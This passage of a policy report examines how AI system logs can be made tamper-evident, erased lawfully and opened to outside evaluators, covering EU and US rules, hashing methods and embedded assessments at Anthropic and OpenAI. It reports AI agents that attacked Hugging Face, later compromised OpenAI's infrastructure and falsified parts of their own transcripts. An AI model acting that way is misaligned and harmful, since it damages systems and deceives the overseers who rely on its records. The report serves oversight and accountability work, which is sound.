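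Under *Article 113*, some parts of the Act already apply, including the rules on general-purpose AI models, which took effect on 2 August 2025. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful of these models to document and report serious incidents. Providers whose generative systems were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to mark their output as artificial. Such a mark helps readers recognise AI-generated text but does not preserve the conversation that produced it.

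### Logging without tamper evidence

Article 12 requires automatic recording but not hashes, signatures or outside copies, so a plain file that Carl can edit could meet its wording. Article 15, also postponed, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to exploit their weaknesses. This requirement fits an intruder better than Carl, whom the bank has authorized. A company can be fined for giving the authorities misleading information, but the Act doesn't require a log that would expose the deception.

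Some legal rules are more specific about how records must be stored. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires stockbrokers to keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can rewrite or erase, or in a system with a time-stamped audit trail that makes it possible to recreate a record after someone changes or deletes it. The rule covers brokers' business records and was not written for AI.

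Technical standards could fill the gap in the AI Act. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are jointly developing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging by AI systems. The draft that went to their national members for a vote in 2025 covers common logging capabilities, requirements and an information model for recorded events. If the EU adopts a standard as a harmonised standard for the Act, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

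The IETF has finished the SCITT architecture, but its formats for AI agents' logs are still individual proposals. The Singapore Consensus by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) includes auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing AI agents, but it is a research agenda with no legal force. For now, a bank that wants a tamper-evident log from its vendor has to require one in the contract.

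### The US accord and state law

The US government has relied on a voluntary agreement with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the launch on 29 September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

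The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House announced these on 3 December:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check that its models are safe | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls on its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
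| Try to convene independent board members to review whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. A company could therefore meet its December deadline just by signing a contract. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls are supposed to ensure that models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways". Compliance would be hard to check without logs, but none of the dated commitments requires a company to keep logs or protect them from alteration.

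California and New York have passed binding laws on frontier AI, but neither law requires a developer to log each answer its models give. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours for incident reports.

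### The right to erasure

Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a person can ask an organisation to erase her personal data, for example when the organisation no longer needs it. But the bank can refuse to erase R3 while another law requires it to keep the record, or while it needs the record for a legal claim. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. datenschutz-notizen, a German blog on data protection, treats the minimum as a "legal baseline" for setting retention periods.

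Once those reasons lapse, the bank has to erase the conversation, but an append-only log is designed to prevent erasure. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, addressed the same conflict in its 2025 guidelines on blockchains. It advised against storing personal data on a blockchain where doing so conflicts with data protection principles, and said that technical impossibility does not excuse a breach of the GDPR.

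Deleting R3 from the simple hash chain would also damage the evidence, because an auditor needs the text of R3 to recompute h(3) and needs h(3) to check R4. The auditor could not tell the deletion from tampering.

The bank can avoid this by storing the personal content outside the log. It would keep the conversation in an ordinary database, and the log entry would contain the record number, the time, the configuration digest and a short value computed from the conversation. The chain covers only the entry, so it still passes every check after the bank deletes the conversation.

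### Why a plain hash can give the secret away

The short value must not be a plain hash of a short personal fact. Suppose the log contains H("income: 41,250"). Anyone could find the income by hashing guesses until one matches, even though nobody can run the hash function backwards. There are only a million whole-dollar incomes below $1 million, so a laptop that computes ten million hashes a second could try them all in a tenth of a second. It could try all one billion nine-digit social security numbers in under two minutes. Deleting the income from the database would therefore achieve little if the log still contained its hash.

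A secret random number, called a salt, prevents this:

c = H(s, text)

The log contains c, while the database holds the text and its salt s. With a salt of 128 random bits, a guesser has to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts for each possible income. At a billion billion guesses a second, that would take around ten trillion years. The bank erases the record by deleting both the text and the salt. Storing the salt beside the hash, as websites often do for passwords, would not protect the income, because anyone who read the salt would again need only a million guesses.

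The customer may still want to prove what the assistant told her after the bank has erased its copy. The signed receipts described earlier contain a hash of each answer combined with a random number, which she receives separately. If the log contains the same hash, she can prove what the assistant said with her own copy of the answer and the random number.

The bank could use a keyed hash instead:

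c = MAC(K, record number, text)

The record number makes identical facts produce different values, so a reader can't tell that two customers have the same income. The bank also needs a separate key for each conversation. If one key covered the whole log, whoever held it could run the same million guesses, and destroying it for one customer would make every other record impossible to check.

### Destroying the encryption key

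Deletion is harder when copies exist. The bank has backups and, if it followed the advice drawn from the Let's Encrypt case, a full second copy of the log under another administrator. It can encrypt each conversation with a separate key before copying it, and put the hash of the encrypted text in the log. Destroying the key makes every copy of that conversation unreadable at once, and the log can still be verified. The keys for a day's 20,000 conversations take up 640 kilobytes.

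The method works only if every copy of the key is destroyed. If an administrator has copied it, or a backup of the key store survives, the conversation is still readable. A regulator may also treat the encrypted text as personal data for as long as someone could have the key. Even after the key is destroyed, the log entry would show when the customer used the assistant, and an account number in it would identify her.

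Erasure also gives Carl a way to hide evidence, since he could fake an erasure request from the customer and destroy the key to R3. The bank should require two people to approve each erasure, and check for open complaints and court orders before carrying it out. A new log entry should then record the request, the legal reason and the approvers, without repeating what the customer said. An investigator could see that a conversation had existed and who had agreed to erase it, but could no longer read the answer.

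### The New York Times preservation order

A court can order a company to keep logs that a user has asked it to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The news organisations suing OpenAI argued that deleted chats might contain evidence of users getting round their paywalls. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, as it had told its users, but the order required it to keep them.

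The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. It also did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's privacy objection in June.

On 9 October Judge Wang approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve chats deleted after 26 September. OpenAI still had to retain what it had already saved and keep preserving data from certain accounts the news organisations identified.

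The parties then disputed who could read the logs. In November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case. Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

A bank that automatically destroys keys must therefore be able to stop when a court orders it to preserve evidence, because the court could penalise it for continuing. The bank also can't promise customers that deletion will always happen on schedule. The order against OpenAI had the least effect on customers whose text OpenAI had never stored, but those customers had given up the chance to have OpenAI investigate a bad answer later.

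### Outsiders who may read the records

Different outsiders need different parts of the log. A witness needs only hashes and counts. The customer can ask for her own data under Article 15 of the GDPR. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 21 of the AI Act will let a national authority obtain a provider's automatic logs by reasoned request. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can obtain documents through the authority that supervises the system.

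AI developers have also begun to let outside researchers read internal records by agreement. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

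OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announces agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each of which works within an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

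The August investigation of the attack on Hugging Face was much shorter. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days in total at OpenAI and took no payment from the company.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | October 2026 | November 2026 | August 2026 |
| Purpose | General risk assessment | A separate topic for each group | One incident |
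| Time | Ongoing, under Anthropic's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce | Six days on site |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to the agreed scope | Over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and high rate limits for analysing them |
| Publication | No company veto, but some redactions | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the broad scope and terms |

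OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than he had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that it fell short but welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the limits on its work. By early December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits may prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users.

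The August team's scope also excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its planned fixes. The team did not see OpenAI's separate report before publication and was not asked to confirm it. The investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their text in response to OpenAI's comments. Even the unredacted transcripts needed checking, because the agents had falsified small parts of some of them.

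### Company redaction and compulsory access

Companies have good reasons to redact. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious actors and that other details, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. A transcript of the Hugging Face attack could contain usable hacking methods, and ordinary transcripts contain users' private questions. If companies could not redact anything, they would probably show visitors less.

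But readers can't judge whether a redaction matters without seeing what was removed. Wijk and colleagues therefore stated at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a similar statement about Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These statements are useful because they come from people who have read both the redacted and unredacted versions.

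In August 2026, for example, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public sentence was accurate as a best guess but omitted how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was.

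The salted hashes used for erasure could also make redactions easier to check. A developer could hash each paragraph of the full report with its own salt and publish the hashes with the redacted version. If a court later ordered the developer to reveal a paragraph and its salt, anyone could confirm that the text had not changed since publication. Together with California's five-year rule, this would ensure that the original still existed and matched the published hashes. It would not show whether the redaction was justified.

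A larger weakness of voluntary access is that the company chooses who gets it, which questions they examine and when it ends. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, which weakens the comparison that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Money is another difficulty because, although METR took none for the August investigation, the auditors under the White House accord will be paid by the companies that hire them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and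 no settled way to fund them.

METR says investigators conducting a thorough incident investigation should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months, compared with the six days its staff and Redwood's spent at OpenAI.

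The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Under the EU's 2026 amendments, it can order a company to provide information or submit to an inspection. A company that refuses faces daily penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

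Compulsory access also carries risks. Every additional reader could leak a vulnerability or lose a password, and government inspectors may understand a frontier model less well than METR does. A government could also misuse the access to favour one company or learn about its critics. These risks are reasons to limit who sees the most sensitive records and to log every reading, but they are weaker reasons to let the company under investigation set the scope of access, since it has the most to gain from keeping that scope narrow.

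A sensible division of authority would let the developer propose redactions to the public version of the record, while someone the developer did not choose reads the full record and decides which redactions to allow. EU inspectors have much of the power this requires, but before December 2027 the AI Act doesn't require anyone to keep the logs of high-risk systems that inspectors might request.
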